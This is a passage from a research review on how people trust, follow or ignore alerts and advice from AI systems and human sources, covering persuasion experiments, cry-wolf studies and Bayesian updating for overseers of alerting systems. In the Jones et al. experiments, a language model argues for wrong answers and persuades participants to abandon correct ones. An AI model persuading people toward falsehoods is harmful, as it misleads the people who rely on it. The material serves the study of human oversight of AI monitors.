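Logg and colleagues' participants received advice without learning how accurate it was. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people an adviser with a track record and varied whether they could see that record.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a copy of the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. Before they started, participants who had a conversation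 read that the adviser might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. Participants who received feedback saw the correct answer after every conversation.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Switched after an always-right record | After a half-right record | After an always-wrong record |
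|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiments 1 and 2 had 123 and 128 students. The last conversation concerned a question the participant had been unsure about. With feedback, people trusted a bad adviser less, but they didn't stop trusting it. After watching it fail four times in a row, 61% still switched to its answer, compared with about 40% expected by chance, even though the same group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference.

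Those two experiments took place at different times, so Experiment 3 assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. The test was also harder, because in the last conversation the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (about 95% on average). With feedback, 67% of participants gave up their correct answer to follow an adviser that had always been right before, and 21% did so for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% followed the always-right adviser and 48% followed the always-wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance.

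People without feedback still noticed some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. But they didn't conclude that an adviser whose arguments they had rejected was a poor source. An overseer might similarly dismiss one implausible alert after another without deciding that the system is unreliable.

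Much of the adviser's influence came from conversation, whereas most alerts are closer to a one-line message. In the last round of Experiment 3, 42% of participants who had a conversation switched, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" stating an answer.

Whether this amounts to automation bias is debatable. Participants often had only their own knowledge as evidence against the adviser, and that knowledge was poor. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Deferring to a fluent adviser on such questions isn't obviously foolish. Participants also earned nothing for being right, and the AI was trying to persuade them, which an honest warning system would not do. The switching rates are therefore a poor guide to how often overseers would obey a bad alert. The finding that people need feedback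 to tell a good adviser from a bad one is better supported, because it held whether they were unsure or confident about a question.

### People as advisers

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. The 263 decision-makers, recruited online, talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant who had the same instructions to persuade, and all of them received feedback. Across five conversations, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65%. The gap was already there in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record.

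This differs from what Logg and colleagues found, because nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had. Most participants with the AI guessed correctly, but human advisers did about equally well whether people took them for humans or machines. The AI's advantage probably came from how it argued. Its messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the human advisers.

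Experiment 4 also contains some support for the rival view, because errors hurt the AI far more than they hurt the human. In the last conversation, the half-right AI persuaded 35 percentage points fewer people than the always-right AI, compared with a difference of only 6 points for human advisers. Jones and colleagues describe this as the AI benefiting more from a good record, but one could equally say that it suffered more from a bad one. Even so, the half-right AI persuaded about as many people as the always-right human (55% and 51%), because the always-right AI was so much more persuasive to begin with.

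Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the Experiment 1 conversations where the adviser disagreed with the participant, the half-right adviser's success fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth, and the always-wrong adviser's fell from 56% to 35%. But the always-right adviser's success rose from 80% to 95%, so a visibly good record may still increase trust somewhat.

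In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) compared AI with a professional adviser rather than another participant. Their 69 participants, who took part as a university course assignment, played city managers forecasting quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. They received advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

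The city's AI had the highest weight, 0.65 against 0.55 for each of the others, when the researchers fitted a single weight to all the forecasts for each source. But it had the lowest when they averaged participants' individual weights, at 0.38 against 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the expert. The single fitted weight depends more on cases where the advice was far from the first forecast. The margins of error overlap heavily, and participants all met the sources in the same order and on different tasks, so the experiment shows no clear preference for either AI or experts.

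A later part of the experiment suggests that small obstacles can matter more than trust. Participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's advice. They obtained the advice in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten, and 20 of the 69 participants never obtained it. Overseers who would follow an alert may not bother to open it.

### Before and after the first mistake

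Much of the conflict between the two views can be explained by what participants had seen before they decided. Logg and colleagues measured reactions to algorithms whose performance participants had not seen. The 2015 experiments found aversion among people who had watched a model make mistakes. People in those experiments who had not seen the model perform either preferred it to the human or were roughly indifferent. Logg and colleagues complain that later papers often cite the 2015 work as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, though it was never presented as such.

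In Bogert and colleagues' third experiment, participants relied more on an algorithm's advice than on a crowd's, but they also penalized the algorithm more for errors. Half of the advice was accurate and half gave twice the true number of people in the photograph. Bad advice lowered the weight participants gave to the crowd's guess by 11 percentage points and the weight they gave to the algorithm's by more than 14. The extra penalty of about 3 points was smaller than the algorithm's initial advantage, so the algorithm still had more influence overall.

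An error reduces trust only if people notice it, however, and Jones and colleagues' work suggests that they often need someone to point it out. The 2015 participants learned the right answer after every forecast, so they couldn't miss the model's errors. The two views therefore differ mainly in what they predict about overseers who receive some information about an alert's accuracy but aren't told clearly whether it was right.

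### What three meta-analyses found

Some studies find a preference for humans before any error, so what people have seen can't explain every result. In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Jackson Lu of MIT and seven colleagues try to explain the rest by the type of task. Their meta-analysis combines the results of 163 earlier studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI to humans only when they see the AI as more capable and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to an individual. According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated the context of each study on both counts.

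Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations; elsewhere they preferred humans by 0.50. These differences are moderate. If ratings follow a bell curve, a preference of 0.27 means that the average rating of AI would exceed about 61% of the ratings of humans. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists fraud detection as a task where people tend to favour AI, and medical diagnosis as one where they resist it. By that logic, people can be expected to be more receptive at first to a system that watches another AI for sabotage than to one that watches hospital patients.

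The conditions leave much unexplained. In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the range that should contain 80% of true effects in the favourable contexts ran from –0.14 to 0.67 after the researchers removed eight outliers. Some studies of apparently suitable tasks will therefore still find aversion. The included articles date from 2022 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about people who now use chatbots every day. Appreciation was also stronger in what people said than in what they did, which gives less reason to expect that it will make overseers act.

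*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a separate meta-analysis of consumers' responses, found a slight average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. Reactions grew less negative over time, and the aversion had almost vanished for judgments of competence in the most recent years.

Another meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, distinguishes bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between AI and human content. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, though less so when the decision felt remote or had little personal relevance. This may help explain why Logg and colleagues' participants, who were revising guesses about songs and strangers, were so receptive. Overseers are decision-makers and are often accountable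 for the result, so surveys of people's opinions of AI warnings probably overstate how readily overseers would act on them.

### A trusting overseer

If people follow machines too readily, overseers will probably give an AI system's alerts more weight at first than they would give the same alerts from an ordinary colleague. The effect is likely to be strongest when overseers haven't examined the case themselves, and weaker if they are experienced professionals.

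Suppose, as before, that an overseer has received ten alerts, each giving a 15% chance of harm, and no harm has followed. Whether the overseer still trusts the system depends on how they interpret those outcomes. Jones and colleagues' participants lost trust when a screen told them that the adviser's answer was wrong. The absence of harm after a 15% alert doesn't show that the alert was wrong, because it fits the forecast and may also mean that a precaution worked. An overseer who sees it that way has almost no new reason to doubt the system and should keep responding to its alerts. But if they treat each harmless outcome as a wrong answer, they will lose trust as the participants did.

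The view also predicts that overseers will be slow to catch a bad system. Suppose the system that raises 500 alerts at 15%, with precautions that cost 1 and harms that cost 10, is wrong, and harm actually threatens in only 3% of the alerted cases. Acting on every alert costs 500 and prevents 15 harms worth 150 in total, for a net loss of 350. An overseer who obeys every alert may keep incurring such losses if nobody checks the alerts against outcomes.

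Automation bias can be most harmful when the system raises no alert. In the original example, 25 of the 9,500 cases without an alert end in harm. A nurse may notice that one of those patients looks grey and confused, which is good evidence that the system has missed something. An overseer who trusts the system too much will dismiss the nurse's concern because the screen shows no alert.

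## The view that false alarms teach people to ignore any source of warnings

The two views so far hold that people treat machines as a special case, either punishing their errors too harshly or deferring to them too easily. A third, older view is that the source matters little, and that people stop responding to warnings that keep proving false, whether they come from a computer or a weather forecaster. On this view, the response depends mainly on the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false. Researchers call the fall in response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect.

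The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the effect of false alarms in the laboratory in the 1980s. He threatened people with painful shocks, then cancelled the shocks, and found that every false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy, according to the science magazine Nautilus.

Safety engineers tend to set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a dangerous event, so most of the alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and gives it as one reason why operators come to respond to alarms more slowly or less often.

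### Answering some of the alarms

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, had 138 students work on demanding computer tasks while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter when a quarter were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% followed an all-or-nothing rule. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed responses only modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, brought the finding to a wider audience, and later alarm researchers have treated it as a benchmark.

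Probability matching makes little sense when people can't tell true alarms from false ones, because then either all of the alarms are worth answering or none are. In the earlier example, there are 500 alerts, 15% of them true, and a precaution costs 1 while a harm costs 10. An overseer who answered 15% of the alerts at random would take 75 precautions and prevent about 11 of the 75 harms, for a total cost of about 713. Answering every alert would cost 500 and answering none would cost 750, so matching would capture only 15% of the available saving.

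Response may not decline this smoothly. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted that operators often respond slowly or not at all when few of a detector's warnings are true. In their experiment, people responded quickly when at least 39% of the alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were, according to Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek's (2014) summary in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*.

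Manzey and colleagues, at the Technical University of Berlin, tested a wider range. Their 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, where they calculated orders for supplies while an alarm flagged containers that might hold a faulty product. The students were split into five groups, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. Everyone practised on 100 containers and then saw the alarm system's actual record, so they did not have to guess how reliable it was.

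In the last block of trials, the 10% group answered about 16% of the alarms, while the 70% and 90% groups answered almost all of them. Average response rates to the less reliable alarms resembled probability matching, but individuals differed widely. Of the 35 people in the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

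The experiment shows that people adjust to the false alarm ratio when they know it, but it isn't evidence of discounting. Participants gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one, whether they had answered a false alarm or ignored a true one. Answering was therefore the better choice only when an alarm was more likely to be true than false. When 10% of alarms were true, the best policy was to answer none, so that group answered too many. But if a precaution is only a tenth as bad as the harm it prevents, an overseer should answer every alarm even when only 30% are true.

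### A chance to look

In a second experiment with 80 new students, Manzey and colleagues let participants check whether a flagged container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which the participant couldn't work on the supply orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Among the 32 people in the groups where only 10% or 30% of alarms were correct, two ignored more than half of the alarms in the last block. The rest kept checking nearly every alarm, even in the 10% group.

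A third experiment lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, which made little difference. Workload did matter in a fourth, which gave participants another task to do at the same time. Checking also reduced how much other work participants did. Those in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 supply orders on average, roughly a fifth fewer than the 75 in the first experiment.

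For a nurse, walking over to look at the patient may be the easiest response to an alert, and these results suggest that people keep making easy responses long after they would have stopped making demanding ones. An overseer who lacks the means or time to check an alert is in a much worse position.

### False alarms, misses and silence

An alarm system can also fail by staying silent when something is wrong. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to alarms, proposed that the two kinds of error have separate effects: false alarms reduce compliance with alerts, and misses reduce reliance on silence. This would be sensible, because if a system sounds too often but has never missed a failure, its silence is still good evidence that all is well.

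Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that people aren't quite this sensible. They had 32 students use a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. One group had no alarm for the gauge and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and a fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

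People with the false-alarm system could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even on trials when the alarm stayed silent, they tracked the target worse than people with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. Misses appeared to affect only how much people relied on the alarm's silence. The false-alarm group was also worse at telling failures from normal readings than both the group with misses and the group with no alarm. Each group had about eight people, so these comparisons are fairly rough.

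Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover in their first experiment. Participants almost always trusted the system's silence as long as it was right at least 86% of the time, even in the group where 90% of the alarms were false. A forecasting game that Nautilus describes fits Meyer's proposal better than it fits Dixon and colleagues' result. In the game, Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had people spend points over ten rounds on protection against extreme seasons. Those whose forecasts gave frequent false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts, while those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not a warning had come.

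Spillover would be expensive in the earlier example of 10,000 cases, where precautions in the silent cases cost far more than they save.

Whether false alarms or misses do more damage may depend on what is at stake. False alarms have often hurt trust and performance more, but *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives a reason to expect the opposite on a railway, where braking for an object mistaken for a person delays the train but failing to detect a person may kill them.

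### Salting the roads

Most of these experiments used alarms about gauges and containers. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) studied warnings based on a probability and a cost-loss ratio, so his work is a closer match for calibrated alerts.

In an earlier experiment, LeClerc asked students to manage a company that salts roads before freezing nights. A computer program recommended salting when it was worth the cost. Because salting was cheap compared with the penalty for an icy road, almost 60% of these recommendations were false alarms, made for nights that did not freeze. On average, the students followed the advice for three nights before abandoning it.

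Roulston and Smith had suggested that forecasters might reduce the cry-wolf effect by warning only at higher probabilities. They would miss more events, but people might heed the remaining warnings more. LeClerc tested this with 388 students and analysed 354, excluding those whose temperature estimates were far from everyone else's and those who salted every night, perhaps to secure the minimum prize. For each of 60 nights, students decided whether to salt the roads and afterwards saw whether the temperature had fallen to freezing. Salting cost $1,000 of virtual money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. This gave a cost-loss ratio of 0.2, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

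The control group saw only a temperature forecast. The other groups received advice from the program, and they differed in how high the chance of freezing had to be before it recommended salt. Half of the people at each threshold also saw the chance of freezing.

LeClerc measured trust on a scale from 1 to 6. His compliance score compares how often people's decisions matched the advice to how often the control group's decisions would have matched it, and a score of 1 means the advice had no influence. He judged decisions by their expected cost, so that luck didn't affect the results. He counted $1,000 for each night a person salted and $5,000 times the chance of freezing for each night they didn't.

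| Threshold for advising salt | Nights advised | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | False alarm ratio | Trust | Compliance score | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,020 |

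The false alarm ratio had a statistically significant effect on all three measures, but only trust followed the pattern in the fable, rising steadily as false alarms became rarer. Compliance rose and then collapsed at the 40% threshold, where the program had no net influence on people's decisions even though they trusted it most. LeClerc suspects that the misses discouraged people from following it. They may also have noticed that the advice was poor, since the program failed to recommend salt on nights when it was worth the cost. Following the program every night would have cost $70,000 over the 60 nights, compared with $55,000 for the 20% program.

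The effects were small. Across the whole range, trust rose by 0.43 points and stayed well below the middle of the scale, and the best and worst groups' decisions differed by about 4% in expected cost. Among people who saw no probabilities, LeClerc found no significant difference in trust, compliance or decision quality between the 20% and 30% thresholds, which is the comparison that matters most for Roulston and Smith's suggestion. LeClerc and Joslyn conclude in the published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), that lowering the false alarm ratio slightly does little good and that adding a probability to the forecast helps more.

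The effects may have been small partly because the four ratios were so close together. A drop from 68% to 53% hardly turns a bad alarm into a good one, and no group had as many false alarms as a calibrated 15% alert produces. In addition, every adviser was a computer program, so LeClerc's design can't show whether students who gave up on the program after three nights were reacting to false alarms from any source or to errors by an algorithm.

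Other laboratory results are also mixed. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watching road scenes ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds. Some earlier driving studies had found similar compliance at quite different false alarm rates.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on tornadoes, hurricanes and floods, much of which found no cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms teach people to ignore later warnings. The paper also reports that 74% of US tornado warnings over one five-year period were false alarms, so Americans have had many chances to learn to ignore them.

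Trainor and colleagues looked for one themselves. They telephoned households within a few weeks of 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010 and completed 804 interviews. They asked what people had done to protect themselves and how often false alarms happened in their area, and compared the answers with each county's actual false alarm ratio over about three years.

People had little idea of the actual ratio. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2, although most of the areas had ratios above 50%. These perceptions did not predict whether people had taken protective action, but the actual ratio did. According to the coefficients that Trainor and colleagues report, a ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering as opposed to doing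 nothing.

It's puzzling that people would respond to a ratio they haven't noticed. Perhaps each false alarm weakens their habit of taking shelter even if they don't keep count. But counties with high ratios may simply differ from others in ways the model left out. All households in a county share the same ratio, so the 804 interviews amount to a comparison of 17 places. The response rate was also only 11%. Trainor and colleagues, who believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence of its kind, urge "significant caution" in interpreting it.

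A larger study, which surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, suggests otherwise. Like Trainor and colleagues, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that people were very bad at estimating how often warnings are false. But residents of areas with many false alarms still sought shelter at some of the highest rates, according to Nautilus.

Where perceptions of false alarms do seem to matter, the evidence is about how people intend to respond. Trainor and colleagues describe work by Ripberger and colleagues (2015) that linked perceived false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker response to hypothetical future warnings. Simmons and Sutter linked high false alarm ratios to more tornado deaths and injuries, but did not observe how people behaved.

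Hurricane evacuations can mean days away from home, but Dow and Cutter (1998) found no sign that false alarms discouraged people from evacuating again. LeClerc interprets their work as showing that residents preferred to judge by their own tolerance for risk and felt that official warnings ignored their circumstances. He also cites an analysis by Baker (1991), in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would do so again. Other field researchers, however, have found that residents often mention earlier false alarms when explaining why they stayed.

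### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

LeClerc's students saw the outcome of each of 60 successive forecasts. Households get no such feedback on tornado warnings. The National Weather Service has no procedure for telling the public that a warning was false, and a family that spent 20 minutes in the basement may never learn whether a tornado touched down elsewhere in the county. People estimate the false alarm ratio at a small fraction of its true value, so they can hardly match their response to the true ratio.

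The stakes also differ. Sheltering takes a few minutes and may save a life, so it's worth doing even if three warnings in four are false. But the scoring in Manzey and colleagues' experiment made it sensible to ignore alarms that were usually false. People at home can also look at the sky or ring a neighbour, and Manzey's students hardly ever ignored alarms once they could check them.

Some people don't regard a harmless outcome as a failure of the warning. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen as predicted, such as a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of these suspected that forecasters were lying. People in laboratory studies have no reason to excuse a false alarm as a reasonable warning.

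### The siren in Carnation

False alarms outside the laboratory can be just as visible as those inside it. Carnation, a farming town of about 2,000 people in Washington state, lies downstream of a 200-foot dam owned by the city of Seattle. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could flood the town. In July 2020, a siren sounded for more than 40 minutes and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Residents fled and got stuck in traffic. A crew working on the warning system had set off the alarm by accident, and seven more false alarms followed over the next four years.

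Everyone in town could hear these alarms, and everyone learned they were false. Collienne Becker, who had expected to die during the first one, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The mayor drives to the evacuation site each time the siren sounds, and says nobody joins him there. But the director of the local senior centre said the episode had left her organisation better prepared. People's reactions were similarly divided after a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018.

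The residents had good reason to trust the siren less. If the dam had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in any year and the siren went off by mistake twice a year, there would be about 2,000 false alarms for every true one. Driving uphill would then be worthwhile only if the flood would do more than about 2,000 times as much harm as the drive. That might well be true for someone who would otherwise drown, so even this siren may not deserve to be ignored. A calibrated 15% alert is about 300 times as likely as the siren to be followed by harm.

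### The same alarms from a person

On the cry-wolf view, an overseer who receives 500 alerts at 15%, and finds no problem behind most of them, will answer fewer over time, whether an AI system or a colleague sends them. If people are averse to algorithms in particular, the overseer should lose less confidence in the colleague than in the AI system. Testing which view is right would require giving two groups the same alerts and outcomes, but telling one group that the alerts came from an AI system and the other that they came from a colleague. None of the alarm studies above did this.

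There are some hints, however. Human forecasters issue tornado warnings, so if Trainor and colleagues' result holds up, false alarms can weaken the response to people's warnings too. In Bogert and colleagues' crowd-counting experiment, an algorithm lost influence when it gave bad advice, and other people who gave bad advice lost more than half as much. That experiment tested poor estimates, not false alarms.

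The two views also differ about misses. If any visible error puts people off an algorithm, a missed disaster should make the overseer less willing to act on the next alert. On the cry-wolf view, a miss should mainly make the overseer trust the absence of an alert less and take more precautions. The views also differ about what the overseer does instead of relying on the algorithm. An overseer who is averse to algorithms asks a person for the same judgment, while one who has heard too many false alarms may not ask anyone.

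How much false alarms reduce an overseer's response should depend on working conditions. Manzey and colleagues' students responded to about one alarm in six when they knew that a tenth were true and could not check them. An overseer who treated alerts with a 15% chance of being true the same way would lose most of their value. Someone who receives dozens of alerts in a shift and learns how each one turned out is in a similar position to those students. But someone who gets one sabotage alert a year, with time to investigate it, is more like a family under a tornado warning, and the surveys give less reason to expect them to ignore it.

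False alarms from one source may also make people less likely to respond to warnings from another. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the University at Albany, told Nautilus that people who receive too many alerts about missing people may switch off emergency alerts on their phones and then miss one about a tornado. Staff in a hospital with several AI systems could likewise stop responding to an accurate one because the others sound alarms all day.

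## Is the loss of trust larger than the errors justify?

When alerts keep proving false, people who lose some trust in them are learning from the record. This becomes discounting only when they lose more trust than the record warrants, so we need to know how much each error should reduce trust.

### What a false alarm should cost

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, gives an answer. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Someone who is 90% confident in a source has odds of 9. After each outcome,

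new odds that the source is good = old odds × (chance of the outcome if the source is good ÷ chance of the outcome if it is useless).

Suppose an overseer receives alerts that each state a 15% chance of harm, and doesn't know whether the system is calibrated or useless. Harm would follow about 15% of a calibrated system's alerts, but only 1% of a useless system's, because 1% is the base rate in the earlier example.

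| What follows the alert | Chance if calibrated | Chance if useless | Multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 85% | 99% | 0.86 |
| Harm | 15% | 1% | 15 |

A false alarm is almost as likely from the good system as from the useless one, so it should lower the odds that the system is good by only about 14%. A true alarm should multiply those odds by 15, which is enough to outweigh 17 false alarms.

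A calibrated system sends ten false alarms in a row about 20% of the time, and a useless one about 90% of the time. Such a run should multiply the odds that the system is calibrated by about 0.22. An overseer who began 90% confident that it was calibrated should now be 66% confident, and should put the chance of harm at the next alert at 10.3%. A precaution that costs a tenth of the loss is still just worth taking. After an eleventh false alarm, the chance of harm drops to 9.8% and the precaution is no longer worth taking.

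There is about a one-in-six chance that a calibrated system's first eleven alarms will all be false, so even a rational overseer will sometimes stop trusting a good system. They should still read its alerts, because a single true alarm would restore their confidence in it to 96%.

Over a longer record, trust can grow even when most alerts are false. In a typical run of 20 alerts from a calibrated system, 17 are false and three are true. That record should raise the odds that the system is calibrated by a factor of about 250.

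These figures depend partly on what the overseer suspects. If they suspect that the system exaggerates, and that harm follows 5% of these alerts, a true alarm multiplies the odds by only 3. But whatever they suspect, a false alarm can't multiply the odds by less than 0.85, which is the figure if harm never follows the bad system's alerts. An overseer who halves the odds after one false alarm at 15% is therefore overreacting, unless they have learned something else, such as that a broken sensor set it off. This assumes that the overseer can tell a false alarm from a case where a precaution prevented the harm.

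### The argument that people overreact

The subtitle of the 2015 paper on algorithm aversion calls people's avoidance of algorithms erroneous. One can set out the argument for that verdict in four steps:

1. People lose confidence in an algorithm when they see it err.
2. They lose more confidence than the errors warrant.
3. They would forgive a person for the same errors.
4. As a result, they turn down the forecaster that they have seen do better.

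The loss of confidence itself is well supported. The other steps need more care, because a large reaction can be a sensible one.

### Expectations that were too high

People who lose confidence in an algorithm may only be correcting an expectation that was too high. At least some of the loss in the larger airline experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues was a correction of this kind. The remaining question is whether people corrected too far.

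A simple model shows how far such a belief ought to fall. Suppose a person expects a success rate of m and holds this opinion as firmly as if they had already seen n cases. After s successes in t new cases, Bayes' rule gives

new expected rate = (n × m + s) / (n + t).

Newcomers to the airline task expected the model to rank 61% of states exactly right, while people who had watched ten of its forecasts expected about 30%, a drop that fits an n of about 6. People's expectations of themselves fell from 33% to 17%, which fits an n of 7 or 8. These rough calculations from group averages suggest that people's opinions of the model and of themselves were about equally easy to shift.

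Answers to another question in the same experiment do suggest that people judged the model especially harshly. Its forecasts were wrong by an average of about 4.3 ranks. People with no experience guessed 5.1, while those who had seen both forecasters guessed 6.5. Their guesses about their own average error stayed close to the correct figure of 8.3. This looks like a true overreaction, and only to the algorithm. But it is a single measure, and in the smaller version of the experiment the equivalent guesses moved slightly towards the truth.

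The better-known confidence ratings can't settle the matter, because nobody can say which rating the model deserved.

### Errors that repeat

People might also be right to take a machine's error more seriously than a person's, because the machine's error can be better evidence of future errors. If a program misreads one patient's chart because of a flaw in its design, it will probably misread every similar chart in every hospital that uses it, while a tired nurse who makes the same mistake may never make it again.

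In the formula, this amounts to a smaller n for the machine. Under Bayes' rule, someone who expects an 80% success rate should lower that estimate to 73% after one failure if their n is 10, and to 53% if their n is 2. Familiarity is another reason for the machine's smaller n, since most people have spent their lives learning how reliable other people are and know little about a new system.

Participants in the 2015 experiments did believe that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. Over the length of an experiment, they were too optimistic. In Study 2, everyone made 15 forecasts with feedback and then ten more without it, and their average error hardly changed, from 29.1 percentiles to 28.6. (Some may have made less effort in the second set because they had already bet on the model.)

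The argument has another weakness as a defence of aversion, because a small n also makes successes count for more. If a machine's performance is so revealing, watching it beat a human should have been especially reassuring.

It also applies only to errors that expose a flaw. Much of the model's error in the MBA task presumably arose because a career is hard to predict from an application form. Similarly, a calibrated alert that gives a 15% risk need not be flawed if the event doesn't happen. An overseer has good reason to doubt similar alerts after finding that one came from a misread chart, but not after finding only that the patient stayed well.

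### Betting on the forecaster that did worse

Neither argument does much to justify the choice of people who saw the model forecast more accurately than the human and still bet on the human. Learning that both forecasters are worse than expected is no reason to prefer the less accurate one. Even the people who overestimated the model's average error, putting it at 6.5 ranks, thought their own was larger.

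The best defence of the loss of trust is that people like to back their own judgment and will give up a little money to do so. Seeing both forecasters perform halved the model's expected lead, from about 14 exactly ranked states to about seven. With a smaller lead, more people could choose their own forecasts without holding any mistaken beliefs. That choice cost them an average of only 40 cents over ten forecasts in Study 1 and 20 cents in the larger airline experiment.

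But this defence doesn't apply to Study 4, where the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. The strongest evidence of overreaction in the 2015 experiments is therefore that people bet against the better forecaster. Those who saw the model's record became less likely to choose the model, even though the record gave them a reason to prefer it.

### Beliefs before and after each answer

Bets reflect preferences as well as beliefs, so it helps to ask about beliefs directly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, did this with 240 US adults. Participants worked through ten questions in each of three tasks: checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. For each question,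 participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

Each participant had their own benchmark. Before each task, participants said what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. The researchers used the gap between these answers to calculate n, a measure of how firmly each person held their opening opinion. For example, someone who expects 60% accuracy and says they would move to 64% after a success or 54% after a failure has an n of 9. The researchers could then calculate how far Bayes' rule would move each person after every outcome.

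On average, people reacted in the right direction but only 52% as strongly as their own predictions implied they should. That estimate uses fewer than half of the 7,200 trials, because many participants gave hypothetical answers that failed consistency checks. With looser checks, which kept most of the data, the estimate was 47% to 49%.

This is underreaction, whereas the argument about aversion depends on overreaction. But the 52% is an average over successes and failures. Someone who ignored every success and reacted fully to every failure could have a similar average and would grow steadily more averse. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have forgiven a person more readily.

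Opinions formed in one task also carried over to the next. People who ended a task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational, because the AI's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on another. That standard seems too strict, since participants couldn't have known the accuracies were unrelated, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. Some of the link may also come from people who give high numbers throughout, since the link almost disappeared when the researchers compared each person only with themselves.

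### Most reports did not move

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67% of the reported beliefs had not changed after feedback. Among those that did change, the average movement was 95% of the Bayesian step. The modest overall reaction therefore came largely from averaging many unchanged beliefs with a minority that moved a good deal.

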